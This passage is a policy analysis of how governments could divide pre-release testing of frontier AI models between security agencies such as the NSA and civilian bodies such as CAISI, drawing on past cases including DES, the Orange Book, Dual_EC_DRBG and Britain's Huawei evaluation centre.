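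Harm to ordinary users is further from the agencies' work. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in one of every 100,000 conversations. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, this would happen about 1,000 times a day, yet testers who sampled conversations at random would need to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one case. They could find problems faster by writing scenarios about vulnerable people, but this requires doctors and child psychologists more than network specialists. Few users would want the NSA to read their real conversations for testing.

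Both problems arise with civil liberties. A model might be able to identify anonymous writers, or build profiles of thousands of people from scattered public data. A privacy regulator would want to measure that danger, while a signals-intelligence agency might want to buy the model for those abilities. Hickok criticises the order for leaving out privacy and civil liberties while giving the government early access to systems trained on data about ordinary citizens. Kosiba has promised that people will "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's own use of AI is legal. That is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't measure what a model would let a police force or a data broker do.

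### The case for letting them test anyway

Supporters of the agencies can point out that protecting networks is also their job. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, argued in 2018 that if the NCSC were separate from GCHQ, the intelligence agencies would still look for software flaws, but the NCSC would be less likely to hear about them or have a say in what happened to them. This is a good reason to include network defenders in decisions about AI models, but a weaker reason to give the final decision to the head of an agency that also attacks. SecurityWeek noted that even in Britain, a committee report had found "unresolved tensions" in the NCSC's position inside GCHQ.

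The agencies sometimes put defence first. Healey and Daniel write that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some of the most dangerous flaws they found. In December 2026 the NSA also warned operators to move away from several encryption methods, although its codebreakers might have gained by staying silent. But AI companies had discovered the new weaknesses in these methods, so the agency could not have kept them secret for long. A better test of its priorities would be a weakness that only the NSA knew about.

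Another argument is that people who use a model every day learn the most about it, but they learn mainly about the abilities they need. NSA staff who spend months using Mythos to look for flaws will discover prompts and tools that a visiting evaluator would not think of in two weeks, and that experience is valuable for elicitation. But an analyst who wants help with foreign networks has no reason to check how the model treats a lonely teenager. The UK AISI also got strong results from its hardest hacking test without using the models for espionage.

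Both countries also have overseers. IPCO began overseeing the equities process at the request of GCHQ's director, and has done so under formal regulations since December 2022. But in its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025), Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its own resources and remit, though it welcomed the first signs of action. In the United States, the congressional intelligence committees can demand classified briefings on the NSA's testing.

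Overseers are best placed to detect lawbreaking, but a biased test may be legal. Nothing in the order would forbid the NSA's director from deciding that a model his staff rely on falls just below the threshold. To find the bias, someone would have to inspect the tasks and run the model again, which takes the same scarce skills as the original test.

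## What happened when these agencies tested commercial technology before?

Since the 1970s, the NSA has vetted a cipher for banks and federal offices, rated commercial computers, and supplied part of a standard for generating random numbers. In Britain, GCHQ oversaw a centre that inspected telecoms equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. Governments have released many of the documents from these older cases, which makes them easier to judge than tests of AI models, where bias might take years to discover.

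### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency that later became NIST, decided the country needed a standard cipher for unclassified data. Few people outside the secret agencies knew much about encryption, so the bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate the designs companies submitted, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) reports that the NSA wanted to be sure nobody could break the cipher faster than by trying every key, and to make no unnecessary changes to it.

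The bureau's first call for designs, in 1973, produced nothing suitable. The NSA began work on a cipher of its own, then learned that IBM was adapting one it had developed for cash machines. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency gave Walter Tuchman, the head of IBM's team, a security clearance and brought him in to work with its staff. The NSA never submitted its own design, because it expected outsiders to distrust an NSA cipher.

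Some NSA staff opposed helping at all. A strong public cipher would protect Americans, but the agency's foreign targets could use it too. Supporters argued that in the long run it mattered more to secure American communications than to read other people's. After they won, the debate turned to limiting the damage to foreign intelligence collection, and the cipher was given a 56-bit key as a compromise.

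Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. IBM had first proposed 64 bits, so the cut to 56 made trying every key 2⁸ = 256 times easier. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote in the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) that he could find no technical reason for the cut, since a 64-bit version would have run just as fast. Steven Lipner, a security engineer on the same review panel, thought a short key had made the cipher easier to build into the chips of the 1970s, but he was comparing it with the 128-bit key of an earlier IBM design.

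According to Schneier's *We Owe Much to DES*, a machine costing about $250,000 found a DES key by brute force in a few days in July 1998. If the machine needed three days to try every 56-bit key, it would have needed 768 days to try every 64-bit key.

The NSA's effect on the rest of the design was better. DES scrambles data with eight small tables called S-boxes, and critics suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in them. Coppersmith finally explained the choices in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He had helped design the tables at IBM to resist differential cryptanalysis, a method in which the attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the results differ. Academics did not publish the method until about 1990. Even then, breaking DES with it took about 160 trillion chosen messages,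 which made the attack impractical.

Coppersmith writes that IBM's own team knew the method by 1974, though people often credit the NSA with this protection. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) concluded that the agency had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes. The committee's staff also found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough but had not tampered with the design. Felten gives the agency more credit for the S-boxes. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the NSA's secret knowledge, but the agency checked the result and certified that it knew of no mathematical weakness.

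The NSA asked IBM not to discuss what it had learned from the agency's tests, because the attack method worked against many other ciphers. The secrecy protected an American advantage, but for about 15 years outsiders could not tell whether the unexplained tables in IBM's cipher strengthened it or hid a backdoor.

Giving the company's designer, Tuchman, a clearance let him act on classified advice, and clearing an AI developer's staff could help them fix a problem found with secret tasks. But outsiders would find an AI model harder to check than DES. The bureau had published the whole cipher and it never changed, so academics could keep attacking it until they understood it. An AI company usually keeps its model's weights secret and replaces the model within months, so outsiders who suspected that the NSA had asked for a harmful change might never get to study the model.

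### Rating computers against the Orange Book

In 1981 the Defense Department set up what became the National Computer Security Center, a part of the NSA that rated the security of commercial computer systems. According to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), Steve Walker, the Pentagon official behind the plan, had considered putting it in the National Bureau of Standards. The military was concerned because people with different clearances had begun to share computers, and ordinary software could not reliably keep top-secret files from someone cleared only for secret ones.

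The centre published its criteria in 1983 in a book with an orange cover. Ratings ran from D, the lowest, to A1. Chokhani (1992) explains what the main ratings required. A C2 system had to identify each user, let people control who could read their files, and keep a log. A B1 system also had to label files by secrecy and stop information from reaching people without the right clearance. For an A1 rating, the company had to use formal mathematical methods to show that its design enforced the rules.

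A company first had to persuade the NSA that its product was worth its staff's time. The agency considered the likely market and the company's finances, and accepted only American firms, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation Program Procedures*. Two or three evaluators visited to assess the design, and three to five then advised the company while it built the product. Five to eight did the main analysis. The company trained them on the system, and they read the documentation. They then wrote a report and defended it before a board of experts. After testing the product at a site the company provided, they went back to the board. NSA managers made the final decision, and the agency published the ratings in a list that it updated twice a year.

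The evaluations were slow. Epstein (1996), in *NIST/NSA Formally Unveils Trust Technology Assessment Program*, reported that contractors in a trial run spent about six person-years getting one version of the Unix operating system through the first board review. That much work would take a team of five to eight about 9 to 14 months, with product testing still to come. By Lipner's count, the programme completed 20 evaluations from 1984 to 1990, or about three a year. The yearly total peaked at 17 in 1994.

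Companies and evaluators also disagreed about what the criteria meant. An early draft had named real products as examples of each rating, but the final book left them out. IBM's add-on security software, which the draft had listed as a candidate for C2, got only C1. Evaluators began to demand detailed design documents even for the lower ratings, though companies thought the criteria didn't require them. A 1988 entry on a forum that both sides used defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

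AI developers could face a worse version of the same problem because the benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is secret, whereas the companies of the 1980s could read the criteria and argue about them.

The centre expected companies to start at C2 and work up to the highest ratings. Few did, because hardly anyone wanted to buy the higher-rated products. Of the 76 evaluations in Lipner's table, 61 were at B1 or below. The strict rules for separating secret files also made some work very awkward. In one experiment, a military email system built on these rules was almost unusable.

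Lipner, who worked on the ideas behind the Orange Book and commented on its drafts, concludes that the harm outweighed the good. Most large companies added the C2 features, such as controls on who can read a file, but might have done so anyway. In the late 1990s independent researchers began finding flaws in commercial products, and the products with official ratings resisted attack no better than the others.

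Orange Book evaluators mostly checked whether a design met a written specification, and a system could meet it and still contain a bug that let an attacker in. AI testers have no specification to check. They give a model a task, such as finding a hidden flag or taking over a simulated network, and observe directly whether it succeeds. Their results can still mislead, but they are closer to what people want to know than an Orange Book rating was.

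### Keeping a rating when the product changes

A rating covered one version of a product, so the NSA required every company to join a scheme for keeping ratings current through updates. An analyst at the company examined each change. For products rated C2 or B1, the company presented changes that affected security to the NSA's expert board. If the agency approved them, the new version kept the old rating without a full evaluation.

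This can work for ordinary software, because an engineer can point to the lines of code that changed and to the parts that depend on them. Extra training may slightly shift billions of numbers in an AI model, and nobody can tell by inspecting them whether the model has become better at hacking, so the testers have to run their tests again. New scaffolding can also make a model more capable without changing the model itself.

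Repeating an AI test is much quicker than repeating an Orange Book evaluation. The UK AISI's automated tests take a few days. An agency could run a short set of tests on every new version of a model and have its specialists review only the versions that do much better than the one before. If its specialists had to review every version, the agency would soon have the same queue as the NSA had in the 1980s.

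### Why the work moved to private laboratories

In the 1990s the NSA and NIST planned to pass the simpler evaluations to licensed commercial laboratories. A laboratory had to pay for accreditation and let inspectors examine its quality controls and its evaluators' backgrounds. The evaluators also had to pass a proficiency exam. The NSA's board would still review the results. Once there were enough laboratories, the NSA would stop taking on new C2 evaluations.

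The new scheme also shifted the cost of evaluation from the government to the companies, which would pay the laboratories. People at a 1996 workshop guessed that an evaluation would cost from $300,000 for a simple system to $2 million or more for a complex one. Some companies saw no point in paying while government offices kept getting waivers to buy unrated products.

Trade was another reason for the change. European countries had their own criteria, so a company that sold in both Europe and the United States might need two evaluations. In 1997 the NSA and NIST formed a partnership under which NIST would accredit the laboratories and validate their results. Government Executive's *NIST takes over security evaluation* (1998) reported that officials hoped large European countries would recognise the ratings. This largely happened under an international standard called the Common Criteria,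 which replaced the Orange Book. According to the NSA, the first four laboratories approved to use it in the United States included two large government contractors, Computer Sciences Corporation and SAIC.

The process was slow even with private laboratories. In FCW's *GAO: Common Criteria is not common enough* (2006), a Cisco manager said that 10 to 18 months was common and that products could be obsolete by the time they passed. He thought it should take no more than six months. The same article mentions an estimate that the testing could take as little as two to four weeks. If that was right, most of the delay came from documents and reviews, and hiring more testers would have done little to shorten it.

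In 2014 the American scheme stopped doing broad evaluations of operating systems because it decided the security benefit did not justify the cost. It now checks specific features with narrowly defined tests. An AI evaluator could do the same, but narrow tests would miss dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to list.

### Congress and the NSA's civilian role

In September 1984, while the centre was rating its first computers, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which gave the NSA more authority over civilian computers. It made the agency's director the national manager for the security of government telecommunications and computer systems, including those that held sensitive but unclassified information. The directive also encouraged the government to help private companies protect their systems.

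Much of the trouble came from a broad definition of "sensitive" information. In 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued a policy that defined the term to include economic, financial and agricultural information. Librarians, database companies and members of Congress feared that a military spy agency would control access to ordinary data. The White House withdrew the policy in March 1987, but by then Congress was working on a law.

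The Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed in January 1988, made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for security standards on federal computers that held sensitive unclassified information. The NSA kept responsibility for classified systems and was to give the bureau technical advice. Congress thus chose a civilian body over a codebreaking agency to set the rules for civilian technology. It renamed the bureau NIST later in 1988.

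The NSA kept much of its influence. In 1989 it signed an agreement with NIST that created a working group, split evenly between the two agencies, to review NIST's planned security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies could not settle a dispute within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and it could go as far as the president. NIST could not act in the meantime. Felten thought that if this process amounted to an NSA veto, it was improper and might have conflicted with the law. The agencies dropped the dispute provision in 2010.

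One early result was a standard for digital signatures. Computer users had asked NIST for a public-key method that could both sign messages and exchange secret keys, but the NSA designed one that could only sign. Lipner, who worked for a technology company at the time, recalled suspicions that the aim was to slow the spread of encryption. Almost all private companies chose a rival method, RSA, which did both.

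### The random numbers of Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers make encryption keys from random-looking numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can usually read what the keys protect. In 2006 NIST published guidance with four ways of generating these numbers, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had contributed to an earlier industry standard.

The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number *s*, publishes *sQ* as its output, and uses *sP* to make the next secret number. Working back from *sQ* to *s* is too hard for any known computer. But whoever picks the points can choose a number *d*, set *P* = *dQ*, and keep *d* secret. That person can multiply the output by *d*:

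*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

This gives the generator's next secret number, from which an attacker can compute every later output. In practice the generator discards 16 bits of each result, but the attacker can try all 65,536 possible values of the missing bits.

The NSA chose the points *P* and *Q*. Researchers pointed out in 2005 that whoever chose the points could have a trapdoor, and in 2006 others showed that the output was slightly biased. Felten thinks the bias alone should have ruled the method out. NIST could have removed the bias by discarding more bits, which would also have blocked the trapdoor, though NIST did not know that then. The NSA said no repair was necessary, and NIST accepted this.

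NIST's staff thought a trapdoor was unlikely, and the Defense Department was already using the method. They published a way for users to generate their own points, but products still had to include the NSA's points to pass NIST's validation programme. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves, and its cryptographers spent most of their limited time on the methods they understood best.

In September 2013 journalists published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence technical standards. NIST soon advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014 it decided to remove the method from its guidance, according to Physics World.

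NIST's director had already asked for an outside review in February 2014. Felten, one of seven experts on the panel, judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had built in a trapdoor. Lipner saw no clear sign that either agency had deliberately tried to weaken the method. He was commenting mainly on NIST's account of events, while Felten also relied on the leaked documents. The NSA sent nobody to the panel's main meeting, and NIST could not share its correspondence with the NSA until the NSA had cleared it.

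NIST's staff admitted they had asked, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" They should have asked whether to include a method that could contain one. In July 2014, the visiting committee recommended that NIST hire more experts, consult outside cryptographers, and be able to reject the NSA's advice when necessary.

The law had put NIST in charge, but NIST could not use that authority well without someone who understood the mathematics. A civilian official who must approve an NSA test of an AI model could be in the same position. If the NSA writes the tasks and reports that a model fell below the threshold, someone outside the agency has to be able to spot a weak scaffold or badly chosen tasks.

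NIST could also have easily fixed the problem by choosing new points through a random public procedure, which would have let anyone check that the points weren't rigged. AI testers have no comparable way to prove that a test is fair. Officials could let a civilian tester draw the tasks at random from a large secret pool, which would make it harder to favour a particular model, but the pool itself could still be biased.

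### Britain's Huawei centre

Huawei began supplying equipment for BT's national telephone network in 2005. British officials worried that the Chinese government might use the equipment to spy or cause disruption, so in 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and funded the centre, whose staff had high-level British security clearances. They examined Huawei's source code and equipment and reported faults to the British phone companies that used its products.

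In 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei seemed to be policing itself, and wanted GCHQ to employ the centre's staff. The national security adviser reviewed the centre later that year and preferred to leave the staff on Huawei's payroll, because they needed full access to its code and engineers. The review gave GCHQ a leading role in choosing the centre's senior staff and proposed an oversight board.

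The board started work in 2014 under GCHQ's head of cybersecurity, who later led the NCSC. Its members came from government, the phone companies and Huawei, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young audited whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre. The board sent its reports to the national security adviser and published unclassified versions.

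Despite these arrangements, the centre's work embarrassed Huawei, which paid for it. In its 2018 report, the board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks of using Huawei's equipment. In its harsher 2019 report, the board found no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. In one product for mobile phone networks, the centre had found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, some old enough to have known flaws. An engineer who fixed one copy could easily miss the others.

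The NCSC blamed these defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. Publishing that judgement let phone companies and foreign governments separate the risk of poor engineering from the risk of state interference, which they might otherwise have confused. A secret report that only rated the equipment as unsafe would have been much less useful to them.

Publication did not lead to quick repairs. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion to improve its engineering, but the work was going to take years. In July 2020 the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and gave phone companies until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had. The immediate reason was a change in American sanctions, which forced Huawei to find new chips and other components. The NCSC judged that it could no longer be confident in the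 security of the redesigned products.

Of these cases, the centre is the closest to a test of a modern AI model, because a security agency supervised cleared specialists who had long-term access to a private company's secrets. An AI developer could pay for a similar team to follow its models from one version to the next. But Huawei had a strong reason to put up with the criticism, since it wanted to keep selling to British phone companies. A large American AI company depends much less on Britain's permission. The centre also looked for faults in equipment with a known purpose, while AI testers are often trying to find out what a model can do.

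For years, Huawei's centre also could not be sure that the source code it inspected matched the software that phone companies had installed. Engineers turn readable source code into the program that runs on a machine, and repeating the process under controlled conditions should produce the same program, but the centre could not do this reliably with Huawei's products.

AI testers have a version of this problem, because a developer can give them one model in November and serve customers a slightly different one in December, with new instructions, filters or extra training. If the testers have a copy of the weights, they can compare its digital fingerprint with that of the model on sale. But when the model runs on the company's servers, they have to trust the company about which version is running.

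## How could the work be divided between security agencies and civilian bodies?

Governments could divide the testing of AI models much as Britain did at Huawei's centre, or in one of several other ways. A security agency can run the tests and decide what the results mean, as under Executive Order 14409. A civilian institute can take charge, with a panel of cleared staff from other agencies or with staff on loan from security agencies. The agencies and the institute can also test for different risks. Alternatively, the government can give outside assessors security clearances.

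To compare these designs, suppose an American company finishes a model in January 2027, and the model finds what looks like a way to take over a database program that thousands of hospitals and several armies run. Someone has to check whether the flaw is real and whether the model can find more, someone has to decide who may use the model, and someone has to tell the database's maintainers. The maintainers could repair the flaw within weeks, but the model would still be able to find others.

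| Design | Access to secrets | Machine-learning skill | Independence | Speed | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security agency in charge | Best | Hard to judge from outside | Weak, because the agency also uses the models | Fast once it has a copy | Weak |
| Civilian institute with a cleared panel | Good if agencies share | Good if it has the money | Fairly strong | Slower when members disagree | Good for unclassified tests |
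| Security staff on loan to an institute | Depends on who is on loan | Good | Fairly strong | Fast once staff are in place | Good for unclassified tests |
| Split by risk | Good | Uneven | Uneven | Fast, because teams work in parallel | Good for the open half |
| Cleared outside assessors | Good | Depends on the assessor | Depends on who pays | Slower, because it adds a step | Depends on what they may publish |

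### A security agency in charge

Under the June order, the company could ask whether its model counted as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director would decide, and the company and the government would then choose the trusted partners. The company found the first flaw itself, so it could warn the database's maintainers immediately. If NSA staff used their copy of the model to find five more, those flaws should go through the equities process, and the maintainers might hear about them late or never.

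The main objection is that nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and judges models against it. The Treasury and CISA help with the standard, but neither has to agree with the director's judgment.

While hospitals are exposed, the urgent job is to warn the database's maintainers, and nobody has to finish judging the model before doing that. A second opinion on the model would take time, but it wouldn't have to delay the warning. A defender of the order could still argue that the NSA is the body most likely to know whether foreign hackers already use the flaw.

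*IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects comments from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that mostly welcomed the order. Theo Bearman saw no apparent role for independent evaluators in designing the benchmark, and doubted that government testers alone could keep up with the number of new models. Bearman also thought that access for more than 30 days would allow more rigorous testing, and wanted the framework to set out how companies should act on the findings before sharing a model more widely.

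### A civilian institute with a cleared panel

CAISI already chairs a panel of this kind, TRAINS. In the example, CAISI would get the model from the company, borrow an NSA analyst and a CISA network specialist, and write the verdict itself. It would send its findings to the company and the database's maintainers, and CISA would warn the hospitals.

Representative Himes, who wanted roles for both the NSA and Commerce, also urged the government to cultivate its relationship with Anthropic, according to Defense One. He warned that a long legal fight between the company and the Pentagon would be a serious liability for national security. Putting a civilian institute in charge could help, because a company that is suing the Defense Department might still give its model to the Commerce Department, where NSA specialists could test it.

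The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a bigger institute, "CAISI+", with separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research, which would coordinate with defence and intelligence bodies. In June, OpenAI also called for a stronger CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). This gives some support to the view that companies prefer a civilian tester, but OpenAI's plan would also override state AI laws, so the company had more than one reason to propose it.

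CAISI can chair a meeting, but it can't make the NSA send its best people or reveal what it knows, and it has little money. Supporters can argue that Congress could fix both problems. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it hire technical experts under special rules, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. That is about ten times CAISI's 2026 budget and slightly more than the UK AISI's, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

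More funding would let civilian bodies hire people with machine-learning skills, but it would not give them access to the security agencies' secrets. A law would have to require the agencies to share what they know by a deadline and provide a quick way to settle disputes. Under their 1989 agreement, NIST and the NSA had 60 days to resolve a disagreement before either could escalate it, which is twice as long as the entire review period under the June order.

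A civilian chair doesn't guarantee openness either. TRAINS has not disclosed the benchmarks it intends to use, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

### Security staff on loan

If the company also gave its model to Britain, the UK AISI could test it with its own engineers and any staff on loan from the security agencies. Testing could start the same day because these specialists would already be at the institute. The institute couldn't block the model, but it would report its findings to the company, and the NCSC would advise hospitals.

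But a GCHQ officer on loan has two employers, and one who watches the model find a new software flaw may feel obliged to tell GCHQ, which might want to keep the flaw secret. The institute could address this in the terms of the loan, for example by requiring that every flaw be reported to the software's maintainers first. GCHQ might then lend fewer people, or only those whose work has nothing to do with hacking.

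Joe O'Brien of IAPS suggests that the government clear a reserve of outside experts in advance and call on them in an emergency. This would avoid the wait of about eight months for a top-secret clearance. Some of the best candidates work for AI companies and could end up testing a competitor's model. The government would have to keep them off such tests, which would leave fewer experts available when an emergency involved several companies.

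### A split by risk

Biden's 2024 memorandum divided testing by subject and level of secrecy. Under a similar split, the NSA would test the database model on a classified network, the Energy Department would test its knowledge of nuclear weapons, and CAISI would test it on ordinary software and observe how it behaved when working alone. The teams could work at the same time, each on the subject it knew best.

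However, teams that each test one skill can miss a danger that comes from a combination of skills. A model may be only fairly good at exploiting security flaws but very good at working unsupervised for days. If the NSA tested only the first skill and CAISI only the second, neither might notice that the model could use both to break into hundreds of hospitals.

Splitting the work can also cause false alarms. Suppose four teams each wrongly flag 5% of harmless models, and their mistakes are independent. If one flag is enough to hold a model back, the government would hold back

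1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

of harmless models. If it waited for two flags, it would hold back only about 1.4%, but it would miss a model that was dangerous in just one way.

Dividing the work by risk settles who tests a model, but not who makes decisions about it. One office could collect all the results and judge the model as a whole, which would put that office in charge. The June order has a decision-maker but covers only hacking. Bearman wants decisions about covered models to also take account of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and of how far a model can speed up AI research by itself.

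### Outside assessors with clearances

Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would leave decisions with the agencies but give them a second opinion. The Defense Department would appoint as assessors some of its federally funded research and development centres, which do research for government sponsors under long-term contracts. Liu's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They have secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Liu compares the plan to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors check the services and government officials decide.

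In the example, the Software Engineering Institute might repeat the NSA's test with its own scaffold. If the model found six further flaws with the institute's scaffold after finding none with the NSA's, the director would learn that the first test had understated the model's ability.

Liu concedes that another assessor adds time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and secure facilities. This addresses the cost better than the delay. If the second test took ten days and had to follow the first, the NSA would have only 20 of its 30 days. The two teams could work at the same time, but they would need twice the secure computing.

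The centres would also be more independent of AI companies than of the Pentagon. A laboratory that relies on defence contracts may hesitate to report that an NSA test was badly designed, though a different sponsor could reduce this problem. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, with independent third parties carrying out classified assessments where feasible.

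Private auditors could also do some of the work. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor might see the database model months before the NSA did, but without a clearance it could not use secret tasks or learn what foreign hackers already know.

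A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for compulsory, independent audits. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and fund them independently, so their income would not depend on pleasing the company.

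The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues against the seemingly simpler option of paying CAISI to run all the tests, because adequate safety tests don't exist yet and people have to develop them quickly. Several competing verifiers may well invent better tests than one government office would. But their results would be harder to compare, and a company could choose the verifier with the easiest test.

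### Choosing the trusted partners

Someone also has to decide who gets the database model early. Liu points out that the order sets no criteria for trusted partners, so outsiders can't tell whether the government chose well. The federation's paper recommends that NIST, after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. One criterion might be maintaining software that hospitals need to treat patients. The database's maintainers could then show that they qualified, even if the NSA would rather they did not have the model.

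Published criteria would tell attackers roughly which kinds of organisation had the model, but not which ones. A greater problem is that some partners couldn't use the model. Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS notes that many hospitals have small security teams and tight budgets, and that they need suitable tools and technical help as well as access.

### Models that stay inside the company

The order's 30-day window applies before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners, so it would never apply to a model that a company gives only to its own engineers and never plans to release. O'Brien wants the NSA to consider such internal models, because companies may keep their strongest systems in-house, either to speed up their own research or because release would be too risky.

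*Under the Radar* (2026), by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, calls this the undisclosed-models loophole. It estimates that in early 2026 the companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. The institute worries that officials won't know what the best models can do, that foreign spies could steal a model stronger than anything the government has, and that an employee could misuse one. The export controls of June 2026 had a similar gap, since the reported text named Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not their successors.

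The paper offers three options for overseeing companies' internal models. Officials could interpret the voluntary framework to cover these models. The president could require leading companies to give the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies access to them. Alternatively, companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their best internal models can do, with CAISI among the recipients. In each case, the duty would start when an internal model, at any stage of development, matched or beat the company's best available model on the classified benchmark.

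Companies can't run a secret benchmark, so they wouldn't know when they had reached that point. They would have to estimate it from public tests or let the NSA test unfinished models, perhaps many times a year. Each extra copy of a model on government computers would also give thieves another target. Monthly reports would avoid most of these problems because the model stays with the company, but officials would have to trust the company's own tests.

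*Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a quarterly survey under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president collect information from industry. If companies finish models at random times and keep each one internal for two months, a quarterly survey would miss about a third of them before release, while a monthly report would miss none.

### What the bills in Congress would change

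The main bills would put civilian officials in charge. Three of them, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test | How release would work | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model | First version in House committees since July; Representative Trahan has revised it |
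| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A company would need approval before release | Senator Schiff introduced it on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release | Discussion draft |

Under the SAFE AI Act, a government evaluator would test the database model before the company's staff could deploy it, which would close the loophole for internal models. Representative Celeste Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, argued that it "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

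The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft in June, would give CAISI the job of studying and reducing national security risks. CAISI would also license organisations to audit developers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The draft would also require AI companies to give the developers of critical open-source software access to models that can find and fix flaws, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. If the database in the example were open-source, its maintainers could then look for the remaining flaws themselves, without waiting for the NSA to share what it had found.

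Hashim and colleagues compare three bills and mention no role for the NSA in any of them. If one of them became law, the agency's director could keep deciding which models were covered unless Congress or a president ended the June order. But companies would care more about the Commerce official who could block a release, and the NSA's influence would depend on what it told that official. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) would give the agency a narrower job, with its AI Security Center developing strategies to protect AI technology from theft.

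None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Even a quick vote might not help in the example. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, the evaluators would probably not start work inside the companies until September 2028. If the database model went on sale in February 2027, anyone could probably download a model as good at hacking by the time the evaluators started, based on the UK AISI's estimate of how quickly open models catch up.
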